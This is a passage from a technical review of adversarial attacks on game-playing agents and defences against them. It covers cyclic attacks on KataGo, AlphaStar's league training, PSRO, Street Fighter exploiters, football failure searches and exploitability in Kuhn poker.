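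The adversary itself transferred less well to other programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it often mispredicted other programs' moves. The adversary loses to amateurs, so even these few wins are surprising. People adapted the strategy more successfully and used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

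Nobody is known to have exploited this weakness before the adversary did, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily since 2019 and a person could learn to exploit it after seeing some examples.

### Training on hand-made positions

After the team published an early version of its results, Wu began training KataGo against the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Keeping the share small protected the program's strength in normal games.

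This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, a version of KataGo with only 32 visits per move won all 50 games against it. The team then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the newer versions of KataGo, which took about half as much computation as the original training. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 with 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but built it slightly differently.

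In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer training of this kind would be enough, and also tested two other defences. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a human would not make, even if it does not play perfectly. They also wanted training an adversary against it to take a lot of compute, and extra search to overcome any remaining weaknesses efficiently.

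None of the defended programs met this standard. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat them.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine extra rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
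| The same program | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | Cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 version. The original adversary never beat it, but fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. At 4,096 visits, the fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games.

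Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use a ring. To encourage exploration, they started training from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones needlessly. KataGo could not recapture after losing them, because doing so would have repeated an earlier board position, which Go's "superko" rule forbids. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life.

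Simple ignorance of the superko rule does not easily explain the gift, because KataGo had trained with the rule and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift also would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. This attack required only 6% as much computation as its target's training, but it worked less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

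In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against a version from May 2024. This adversary built a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The original adversary had won 97%, but against KataGo using one-sixteenth as many visits. Training on known examples had made the attack harder but had not taught KataGo to handle rings in general.

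### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One objection to Wu's defence is that it used too few examples, mostly chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. During each defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, which helped it keep its general skill.

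With 256 visits per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against whichever adversary it was training to beat. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary generally played weakly.

The ninth adversary still beat the final KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Its training used 26% as much computation in total as its target's. Like its predecessors, it captured a ring, but it kept the group inside the ring very small. Humans can handle this variation about as easily as the others.

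Forgetting does not explain the result. The final KataGo could still beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, counting the original one, because its training data included games from every round. Yet it often lost to a tenth that used the same basic idea.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. This is a fairer test because a real attacker would not have taken part in the defender's training. The adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the adversary first leads KataGo to make "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are usually strong connections, but here they become parts of a vulnerable ring.

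Even after long training, this adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack when it searched a lot. At 256 visits, however, the adversary learned to beat the defended KataGo sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one.

Most of the computation went into finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient attack methods could make it practical to train against many more adversaries. They also argue that the defender needs to learn more from each one. Adding adversaries will be an inefficient way to make KataGo safe if it has to train against every variation of an attack before it can resist it.

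### Replacing the network

The programs known to lose to cyclic attacks mostly use convolutional neural networks. Two of them, FineArt and Golaxy, can't be inspected but probably have a similar design. A convolutional layer calculates the value at each point from the values at nearby points, so information crosses the board only after many layers. Wu gave KataGo extra components that gather information from the whole board at once, but most of its processing was still local. A ring of stones can cover a large part of the board, so this design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness.

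Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can draw on information from every other point in a single layer. The program learned entirely from games against itself. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

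The transformer program had the same weakness. A fine-tuned adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

A different network design can still reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and compared it with a purely convolutional network on 24 games from the original cyclic attack. The hybrid's average squared error in judging the ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. The hybrid also reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But the test used existing games against one known adversary, and KataGo's history shows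 that such gains may not last once a new adversary trains against the improved program.

### KataGo in 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it once misjudged, but that the basic problem remains unsolved. Examples help, but the number of possible combinations is enormous because rings can differ in size, eyes and liberties, and several groups may be trying to capture one another at once. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct blind spots continued through 2025.

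The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026. It described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in late August. They are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and they follow years of extra training on difficult positions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these new networks against cyclic attacks. Their high ratings don't show whether they can resist such attacks, because the project calculates ratings from games between KataGo networks. It uses a variety of networks to limit rock-paper-scissors effects, but none was trained to exploit the newest one. Given the earlier results, it would be unwise to assume that the switch to transformers has removed the weakness.

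KataGo also lost a widely reported match in July 2026, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns.

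After losing the first game badly, Shin concentrated on protecting this early lead. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing a long opening sequence that settled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won the final game by 11.5 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, describes the final game as a contest for territory without fierce fighting.

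This was ordinary strong play, not a cyclic attack. The result suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human is limited under these conditions, since it could not reliably make up 17 points. The world's best player needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo at normal Go, whereas Pelrine could give an earlier KataGo bot nine stones and still win by exploiting its blind spot.

### What causes the weakness

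Wu's explanation begins with how players recognise eyes. Not every enclosed empty point is a real eye, because the opponent may be able to capture some of the stones around it. Players can usually treat an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule can fail when a group forms a ring. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, for example, two eyes that look false are enough to keep the group alive.

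Wu suggests that networks learn similar rules because the rules work for almost every group in their training games. Rings are rare, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the exceptions. In an earlier comment that Tseng and colleagues cite, Wu proposed that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

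A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* proposes a more specific mechanism. To count a group's eyes, the network may pass partial counts from one part of the group to the next. In a ring, a count could travel back to its starting point, where the network would add it again, so it might count one eye as two or more. Groups with at least two eyes are almost always safe, so the network would rate the ring as almost certainly alive. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why KataGo estimates such a high chance of winning just before the capture.

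There is better evidence that the ring itself matters. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that KataGo's misjudgement often disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the edit preserves the other important features. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a comparison of the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity differed clearly in a few parts of one layer, and Wu's training on cyclic positions changed the activity in those same parts.

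Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A network may explore less when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. This would explain why several independently developed programs share the weakness, since they learned in similar ways.

The transformer experiment cannot settle the question, because it changed the network but kept the self-play. It shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, but the transformer could still have learned a local rule from similar games. Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might solve the problem.

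The hybrid-network study provides some evidence that self-play is not the only cause. To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players instead of through self-play, and the convolutional network still did badly on the cyclic positions. This fits Wu's view that the main problem is how rarely rings appear in training, because they are presumably rare in human games too. The hybrid did better after learning from the same games, so network design also seems to matter.

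Another possibility is that deep learning in general is poor at learning this kind of concept. People usually understand the danger after a few examples, but KataGo still failed on new variations after training on many. Self-play alone can't easily explain this, because the later training included games against adversaries and positions chosen to teach the concept.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Networks learn rules that work on common groups but misapply them to rings. Self-play fails to correct the mistake because both sides share it and rarely create the positions that would expose it. Testing this would require a strong Go program that learned in a substantially different way.

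Both research teams name training against a population of opponents as a promising alternative, along with the equilibrium-seeking methods used for the board game Stratego. Neither team tested a Go program trained either way, and nobody is known to have tested a population-trained one since.

Simply adding more self-play agents might not help much. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt all lose to cyclic attacks, even though different groups developed them, so a population of agents that differ only in their random starting weights could easily share a weakness. Agents whose task is to find weaknesses in the others would be more likely to expose it, since a dedicated adversary found the one in KataGo. But the nine rounds of attack and defence suggest that these agents would also need to find many different attacks, or the main agent would have to learn a more general lesson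 from each one.

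## Leagues of opponents in StarCraft II, Street Fighter and football

In 2019, three years before the cyclic attack on KataGo, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach the top rank of human players at the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained it in a league, a population in which some agents existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The league made AlphaStar stronger and less likely to lose the ability to beat earlier strategies, but people still found simple strategies that beat it. Other researchers later trained new attackers against league agents for Street Fighter II, and the attackers won more than 90% of their games.

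In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Strategies tend to beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, an early attack may defeat a player who has spent everything on economic growth but fail against one who built defences first. The player who built defences may fall behind one who invested in growth.

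### How the AlphaStar league worked

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting the moves in 971,000 recorded human games. The resulting "supervised agent" already ranked above 84% of human players. Every member of the league started as a copy of this agent, then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

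The league contained twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three playable races. As they trained, the league regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, as future opponents.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When the league saved a copy | Reset to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and saved players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
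| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After 25% of saves |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use, so they had to play well against everyone. A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, even if any other opponent could easily beat it. A league exploiter looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to become good all-round players.

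Suppose a main agent defends badly against early air attacks. A main exploiter discovers this and starts winning over 70% of their games. The league saves a copy of the exploiter and resets the original, which starts learning again and may find a different way to win. Meanwhile, the main agent keeps playing against the saved copy until it learns to defend against early air attacks. Over 44 days of training, the league created almost 900 players.

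Like the Go adversary, a new exploiter needs opponents it can sometimes beat. A main exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games therefore spent about half its time playing earlier, weaker versions of the main agents.

### Choosing opponents

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against saved players, and 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents for the last group, they used that 15% for more self-play.

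The league chose saved players by a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. Ordinary fictitious self-play draws every past player equally often, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. The prioritised version uses the agent's win rate against each opponent. If agent A beats opponent B in a fraction x_B of games, the probability of drawing B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

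where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f sets the priority. The standard choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest, and does so more strongly as p increases. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about A's own strength.

The table applies these rules to four opponents with invented win rates, using p = 2.

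| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal sampling | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Closest in strength, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

Prioritised sampling matters most when a large league contains one dangerous opponent. Suppose the agent beats 899 saved players in 95% of games but wins only 10% against one exploiter. Under equal sampling, the agent would face the exploiter in about 1 game in 900. Under the (1 − x)² rule, it would face the exploiter in about 1 game in 4, because the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the other 899 players have a combined weight of only 2.25. The frequent losses would give the agent a strong training signal to correct the weakness, but only after some agent in the league has found it.

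The "hardest first" rule never selects an opponent that the agent beats every time, so the agent could forget how to beat that opponent without anyone noticing. OpenAI's scheme for Dota 2 carries the same risk. AlphaStar's designers guarded against this by running extra test games on separate machines to keep the win-rate estimates up to date. If the agent began losing to an old opponent, the rule became more likely to select that opponent.

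### What past opponents and exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each part of the league contributed in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents when the league contained only main agents. A higher Elo rating means a stronger player. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

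| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best mixture, but the agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Adding past opponents largely solved this and barely changed the rating. Prioritised sampling gave a higher rating than equal sampling, but hardly changed how much the agent forgot.

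Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also assessed exploitability by comparing whole leagues, letting each one mix its members in the best proportions against the other. The score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. This is good evidence that exploiters made the league as a whole harder to beat, but weaker evidence about a single main agent, which is what people played against.

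These ratings are also limited evidence about exploitability, because the test opponents included no new exploiters trained against the finished agents. They did include agents from an earlier stage of full league training and agents that had learned particular human strategies.

Human data mattered even more than exploiters. With only main agents in the league, an agent that learned without any human data reached an Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it fully. The benefit came partly from starting as a good imitator, and partly from penalising the agent for straying too far from human play and rewarding it in some games for following a build order taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries air units, so it is unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance. Much of the league's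 variety therefore came from human data rather than competition between agents.

### Weaknesses that people found

DeepMind tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on StarCraft II's public online ladder. The final agents won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Because the accounts were anonymous, opponents had little chance to study how it played.

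Even so, some Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, as Huang, Wu and colleagues found when they studied the published recordings for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). One was the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers close to the opponent's base early in the game. A player can spot the attack in time by sending a unit to scout, but AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively.

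DeepMind had tested its agents against this kind of strategy. During training, it measured the main agents against 17 agents that had each learned to follow a chosen plan, such as a cannon rush. The main agents beat more of these opponents as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign of increasing robustness. The human victories suggest that an agent that beats another agent's version of a strategy can still lose to a skilled person's version. KataGo likewise learned to resist known cyclic attacks but lost to new variations.

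An earlier version of AlphaStar also lost to a person who found a flaw. It won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018, but MaNa beat a modified version in a live game in January 2019. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that MaNa won by exploiting an obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. The two professionals faced a different agent in each of the eleven games, so neither could practise against any one agent.

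That defeat is limited evidence against league training. Unlike the earlier agents that had beaten MaNa, the losing agent could see only about one screen of the map at a time, and it had trained for half as long. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mattered more than flaws present all along. The cannon rush defeats are more informative because they involved the fully trained 2019 agents.

### Exploiters that stopped finding weaknesses

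During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit, but the same would happen if weaknesses remained and the exploiters could no longer find them. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and concluded that the exploiters gradually lost this ability. They suspected that an exploiter that started from human imitation and searched freely had little chance of finding a strategy good enough to beat a strong main agent. The human victories fit this explanation, but the main agents may also have improved.

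Huang and colleagues therefore had each exploiter practise one strategy until its next reset, giving it time to become good at that strategy. One kind of exploiter starts as a copy of the latest main agent and practises a strategy that already wins often for the main agent. It looks for weaknesses in the details of play, such as how units fight. Another kind starts from the supervised agent and practises a strategy that the main agent has not learned to carry out properly, so it is more likely to reveal a gap in the main agent's overall strategy.

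They also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and every 30 seconds they rewarded an agent if its scouting had improved this prediction. This was a direct response to the scouting failure behind AlphaStar's defeats.

The agent ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games against four professionals. It played 20 games against each of three of them, which gave these players more chance to learn how it played than an anonymous ladder game would. The professionals were very strong players, so their 30 wins do not necessarily mean that ROA-Star had a simple weakness.

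### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's designers chose the league's opponent shares by hand. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead calculate which mixture of opponents to train against. An "oracle" here is any method that finds a best response. PSRO repeats four steps:

1. Play the agents in the population against one another and record their average results in a table.
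2. Treat the table as a small game in which each side's only move is to choose an agent, and calculate the equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new agent to be a best response to opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the population contains only "always rock", the mixture is all rock and the best response is paper. Adding paper makes the equilibrium all paper, because paper beats rock, and the best response is then scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium mixture uses each a third of the time. No response can beat this on average, so the procedure stops, whereas fictitious play only gets closer and closer to the same mixture.

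PSRO succeeds here because three strategies cover the whole game and each best response is exact. A video game has too many strategies to list, and reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response. If it misses a winning response, PSRO can stop improving while the population remains exploitable.

As with fictitious play, the protection comes from the mixture of agents rather than any single one. In the example, the last agent added always plays scissors, so it loses every game to rock.

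### New exploiters in Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such methods produce agents that are hard to exploit. A chapter of Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, is based on these experiments, which date from June 2024.

Both players controlled the Street Fighter II character Ryu and saw only images of the screen. Li and colleagues first trained an agent against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then used that agent as the starting point for several kinds of two-player training. In independent learning, two agents learn at the same time by playing each other's current version. The two-timescale method does the same but makes one agent learn much more slowly. Fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training all train agents against stored opponents, and differ mainly in how they choose among them.

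The team then took the highest-rated agent from each method for each side of the screen, froze it and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. In the table, the figures before and after each slash are for agents playing on the left and right, respectively. Training steps are approximate.

| Training method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | New exploiter's win rate |
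|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | Not given | Not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

An exploiter would win about half its games against an unexploitable agent, but these exploiters' average win rates ranged from 88% to 100%. League training gave the best result on the left side and PSRO the best on the right, but each did slightly worse than both independent methods on the opposite side. These differences are small compared with the variation across three runs. More clearly, almost all the two-player methods did better than training only against the built-in opponent, though only modestly.

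On the left, the league agent was rated 600 Elo points above the independent learner, which would normally predict winning about 97% of games between them. Yet a new exploiter beat the league agent 94% of the time and the independent learner 96%. League training used about fourteen times as many steps and produced an agent that was much stronger against existing opponents but about as vulnerable to a new one as the independent learner.

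The league appeared to work during training. At one stage, Li and colleagues found that a main exploiter on the right beat all the saved versions of the left-hand main agent with high probability, but the current main agent had learned to beat that exploiter and nearly every other opponent on the right. A league is supposed to create this cycle of attack and repair. The cycle removed the weaknesses that the league's own exploiters had found, but new exploiters found others.

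Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks. The agents had learned some sensible responses, though, such as blocking when a person attacked.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about leagues in general. Its agents were not especially strong, and the game's built-in opponent beat most of them. They also lacked the human recordings that gave AlphaStar much of its variety. Better-trained leagues might resist attack better.

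The test also did not measure PSRO's full theoretical protection, which applies to the equilibrium mixture of agents, because each exploiter attacked a single agent. Li and colleagues report how often the exploiters eventually won, but not how much training they needed. A larger population delayed the first successful attack in Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiments, and league training could have caused a similar delay without changing the final win rate.

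### Searching for mistakes in football

An exploiter has to learn a strategy that wins from the normal start of a game. Another approach is to place an agent in many situations and look for ones it handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents a method of this kind called MADRID. Without training a new attacker, it tests TiZero, an agent that learned to play simulated football through self-play.

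MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which aims to find many good solutions that differ from one another. Here, a good solution is a starting position that exposes a serious mistake. MADRID divides the football pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and tries to find the worst mistake in each, so it searches the whole pitch. An ordinary search for the single worst position might return hundreds of slight variations on one mistake near the goal.

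MADRID looks for TiZero's mistakes by measuring regret, the difference between how well TiZero does from a position and how well it could have done by playing differently. Poor results alone don't show a mistake, since some positions are bad for any player. MADRID estimates regret by comparing TiZero with reference policies, which are other agents that can play the same game. If TiZero scores from a position 20% of the time and a reference policy scores 50% of the time against the same opponent, the estimated regret is 0.3 goals per attempt. If neither ever scores, the estimate is zero, because there is no evidence that TiZero could have done better.

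The search then works as follows:

1. Generate some starting positions, measure TiZero's regret in each and store them in the grid.
2. Pick a stored position and change it slightly, for example by moving the ball or some of the players.
3. Measure the regret in the new position and find its cell from the ball's location.
4. Store the new position if the cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the position already there. Then return to step 2.

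The archive has a separate layer for each reference policy, so one cell can hold different mistakes revealed by different policies. Small changes to a bad position may produce a worse one, or a new kind of mistake in a neighbouring cell.

The failures in Samvelyan's thesis include positions in which TiZero's players are caught offside. A team loses the ball for offside if it passes to an attacker who is too far forward when the ball is played. An agent can make this mistake in certain positions and still win most of its matches, because those positions may be uncommon or the lost ball may not lead to a goal.

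### What exploiters and situation searches can find

A successful exploiter gives stronger evidence of a practical danger, because it reaches the dangerous position from the start of a normal game and wins. But once it has found one reliable way to win, training does little to push it towards others. Resets in the league were meant to solve this problem by making exploiters start again. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments with simulated fighters, a second weakness appeared only after retraining had blocked the first attack.

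A situation search can find many errors, including ones too small to decide a game by themselves. It also shows where the errors occur, which may help designers choose additional training positions like those KataGo's developers used against the cyclic attack.

The main drawback is that some of the positions may never occur in real play. An agent's strong midfield play might keep opponents from creating the arrangement that confuses its defenders. Designers could check this by training an exploiter to reach the positions from a normal start. Success would show that the positions were a practical weakness, although failure would not prove that they were unreachable.

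Regret also depends on the reference policies. If they all make the same mistake as the agent, the estimated regret is zero and the search misses the mistake. This would be a serious limitation in Go, where several independently developed programs misjudge the same rings of stones. An exploiter can find such a mistake even if no other policy plays the position correctly, because it can learn from its own wins.

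Samvelyan's thesis describes MAESTRO, a training method that combines the two approaches. It keeps a population of opponents and a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent, and trains an agent on the pairings in which the agent has the highest regret. In Laser Tag and car racing tests, the opponent and the map that were hardest on average did not necessarily make the hardest pair, so choosing each separately could miss the agent's worst weakness.

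### Keeping a population varied

Variety helps a population only when it exposes new weaknesses, so designers have to decide what should count as a difference between two agents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared several definitions of difference in three simple games.

The method extends quality-diversity search to both sides of a contest. It fixes a set of opponents on one side and searches for varied, successful players on the other. The sides then swap roles, and the important decision is which of these players to use as the fixed opponents for the next round.

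The original version used an image model to compare pictures of games and chose players whose games looked different. Anne and colleagues instead held a tournament and recorded how well each player did against each opponent. They grouped players with similar patterns of results and kept the best from each group. Two players that move differently but do well against the same opponents would therefore count as similar.

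One game had a fast cat that turns slowly and a slower mouse that can change direction at once. In a final comparison, the best cat beat 57% of the mice with the tournament method, 42% with players chosen by appearance and 40% with players chosen at random. In the video game Pong, the tournament method also did better than the other two, which again performed about equally well. How varied opponents look to people or image models may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will teach an agent anything useful.

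The tournament method improved the quality of the best players more consistently than it improved diversity. Anne and colleagues estimated what share of the different challenges each set of players covered. They compared the methods on both sides of three games, and the tournament method covered more than random selection in three of the six cases and less in the other three. It also required many extra games to decide which players to keep.

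*Digital Red Queen*, another recent project that Anne and colleagues describe, combines self-play with a varied archive. Language models write small programs that compete to survive in a shared computer memory, and each new program competes against all the earlier winners. In each round, quality-diversity search keeps several kinds of program while looking for the next winner. This addresses both forgetting and lack of variety, but every opponent still comes from the same process.

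The Pong results show that a population can be robust even when no single agent in it is. Under every selection method, even the most robust player in the final set lost every point to at least one opponent. Yet for each opponent in the tournament, the set contained a player that could at least draw. Taking advantage of this would require knowing which player to use before the match began.

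## Poker-like games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly

In small poker-like games, a computer can calculate the best possible attack on an agent exactly. With simulated fighters, Go programs and StarCraft agents, researchers could find weaknesses only by training attackers or letting people play, and a failed attack never proved that an agent was safe. Plain self-play can cycle between strategies in poker-like games without settling, but a simple penalty for predictable play largely prevents this, and the resulting agents are less exploitable than those from several more elaborate methods. However, nobody can do the same calculation for a game as large as Stratego, and low exploitability offers no protection if the rules change.

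### Why players have to mix their actions

A poker player needs to make some choices at random, because always doing the same thing with the same card reveals the card. Perfect play in chess never requires this, since both players see the whole board. Kuhn poker, a tiny game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, shows how this need for randomness makes self-play unstable.

Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can pass or bet one more chip, and if they pass, the second player has the same choice. After a bet, the other player must either call, by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

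Suppose the first player always starts by passing, and the second player has to decide whether to bluff with a jack.

1. If the second player never bluffs, every bet means a king, so a first player with a queen should fold.
2. If the queen always folds, the second player should bluff with every jack. The bluff wins 1 chip from a queen and loses 2 to a king, an average loss of 0.5, whereas passing always loses 1.
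3. If the second player always bluffs, half the bets that a queen faces come from a jack. Calling then breaks even, while folding loses 1, so the queen should call.
4. If the queen always calls, every bluff loses 2 chips. The second player should stop bluffing, which leads back to step 1.

The solution is for the second player to bluff with a jack one time in three. Three-quarters of the bets that a first player holding a queen faces then come from a king, so calling loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding. If the first player also calls with a queen one time in three, the second player loses the same amount on average with a jack by bluffing or passing, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

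Both players have to keep choosing at random, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning methods can produce only fixed choices. Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, can represent the right probabilities, but in plain self-play they generally circle around them, move away from them or behave chaotically.

### Calculating exploitability by hand

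*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives the exact exploitability of several simple strategies for Kuhn poker. One is the "nit", poker slang for an overcautious player. The nit bets and calls with a king, and passes and folds with any other card.

An attacker who knows the nit's policy still can't see its card, so the attacker has to choose one action for all the situations that look the same. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information state. For example, an attacker who acts first with a jack could be facing a queen or a king. Betting wins 1 chip if the nit has the queen, because it folds, and loses 2 if it has the king, for an average of −0.5. Passing loses 1 either way, so the attacker should bet. With a queen, passing averages 0 and betting averages −0.5, so the attacker should pass.

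Acting second is easier for the attacker, because the nit bets with a king and passes with any other card. The attacker should fold if the nit bets. If the nit passes, the attacker can bet and take the pot.

| Attacker's card | Nit's card | Attacker's result acting first | Attacker's result acting second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | −2 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
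| Queen | King | −1 | −1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | +1/6 | +1/3 |

Exploitability is half the sum of the two averages, or 0.25 chips per hand, which matches the figure that Murgoci and colleagues report.

Yet the nit breaks even against equilibrium play if the players take turns going first. Another of their simple players, which always bets its queens and plays its kings timidly, loses 0.17 chips per hand to equilibrium play, but its exploitability of 0.22 is slightly lower than the nit's. Equilibrium play protects a player from losses but doesn't target an opponent's mistakes, so breaking even against it is poor evidence that a player is hard to exploit.

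A computer can apply the same method to larger games. It starts from the last decisions and works backwards, weighting each hidden possibility by how likely the policy was to produce it. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in under two minutes for games with up to 27 million information states, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker.

### Seven thousand training runs

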